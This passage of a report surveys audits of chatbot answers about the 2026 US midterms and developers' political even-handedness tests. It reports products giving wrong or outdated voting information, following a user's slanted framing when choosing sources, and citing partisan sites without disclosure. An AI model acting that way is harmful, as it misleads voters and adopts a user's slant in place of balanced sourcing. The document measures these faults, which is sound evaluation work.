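Its findings on sources help auditors assess search and summary separately. On average, 29.8% of the websites cited in an overview appeared nowhere on the first page of results for the same search, so that page is not a reliable record of the material the model worked from. The cited websites had higher credibility ratings than the first page as a whole, but slightly lower ones than its top three results. The credibility of the sources was largely unrelated to whether the claims were supported.

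### Audits of answers about the 2026 midterms

Several groups audited chatbots before the US elections of November 2026. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, come closest to recording everything an auditor needs. Every day for 18 days, they asked five models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races, and collected more than 15,750 answers. For each answer, they recorded what the model searched for, which pages it found and which ones it cited.

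The models searched for different things. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in 6%, while GPT and Gemini looked mainly for positions. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own sites, while more than half of Claude's were to news. Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day, so we can learn very little about one product by auditing another. Miyazaki and Thompson sorted the sources by type, and their categories don't show which party an answer helped.

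The wording of questions had a large effect on which sources were cited in a bigger audit by Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, summarises 151,872 answers from seven products. When a question repeated an attack on a candidate, the share of citations going to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%. Local news rose to 31%, and partisan outlets rose to only 8.3%. A product that followed the user's framing when searching for sources would produce this pattern. However, all the attacks were on Democrats, so the audit can't show whether the products treat the two parties alike.

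The audit's best-known result is that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. This figure measures accuracy on questions with a correct answer, such as registration deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

NewsGuard checked whether chatbots cite partisan websites that imitate local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 answers from seven chatbots cited at least one such site, and that only one answer identified a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells source ratings, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need them. The missing disclosure is a problem for readers, but citing a partisan site doesn't make an answer one-sided, since an answer might cite one from each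 party and describe both fairly.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports a 90% chance that an answer about the midterms is flawed. An answer counts as flawed if it contains a factual error, has a clear partisan lean or cites a foreign state-controlled outlet. Because a wrong date counts the same as a slanted summary, the figure can't be used as a rate of bias.

### Tests by journalists and developers

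News organisations mostly test whether chatbots handle journalism accurately. In *We compared eight AI search engines. They're all bad at citing news* (Columbia Journalism Review), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether search tools could find and cite news content, and found that they tended to give wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran a broader test, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated answers to questions about the news for accuracy, sourcing, context and separation of opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Of these four criteria, separation of opinion from fact is the closest to the faithfulness of a summary.

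Developers' own tests focus on political even-handedness. OpenAI's 2025 test uses questions on about 100 topics, worded from neutral to heavily slanted, and checks the answers for faults such as covering one side more fully or adopting the user's slant. It excludes web search, so it can't detect bias that comes from the pages a product finds.

Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A judge compares how helpful the two responses are, and separately checks whether each one refuses the request and whether it acknowledges the other side. The helpfulness comparison measures whether users on both sides are treated equally. GPT-5's two reports on bottled water could do well on that comparison, because each user got a long, well-sourced case for the view in the question. The same reports would fail DeepTRACE's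 test if neither contained a statement from the other side.
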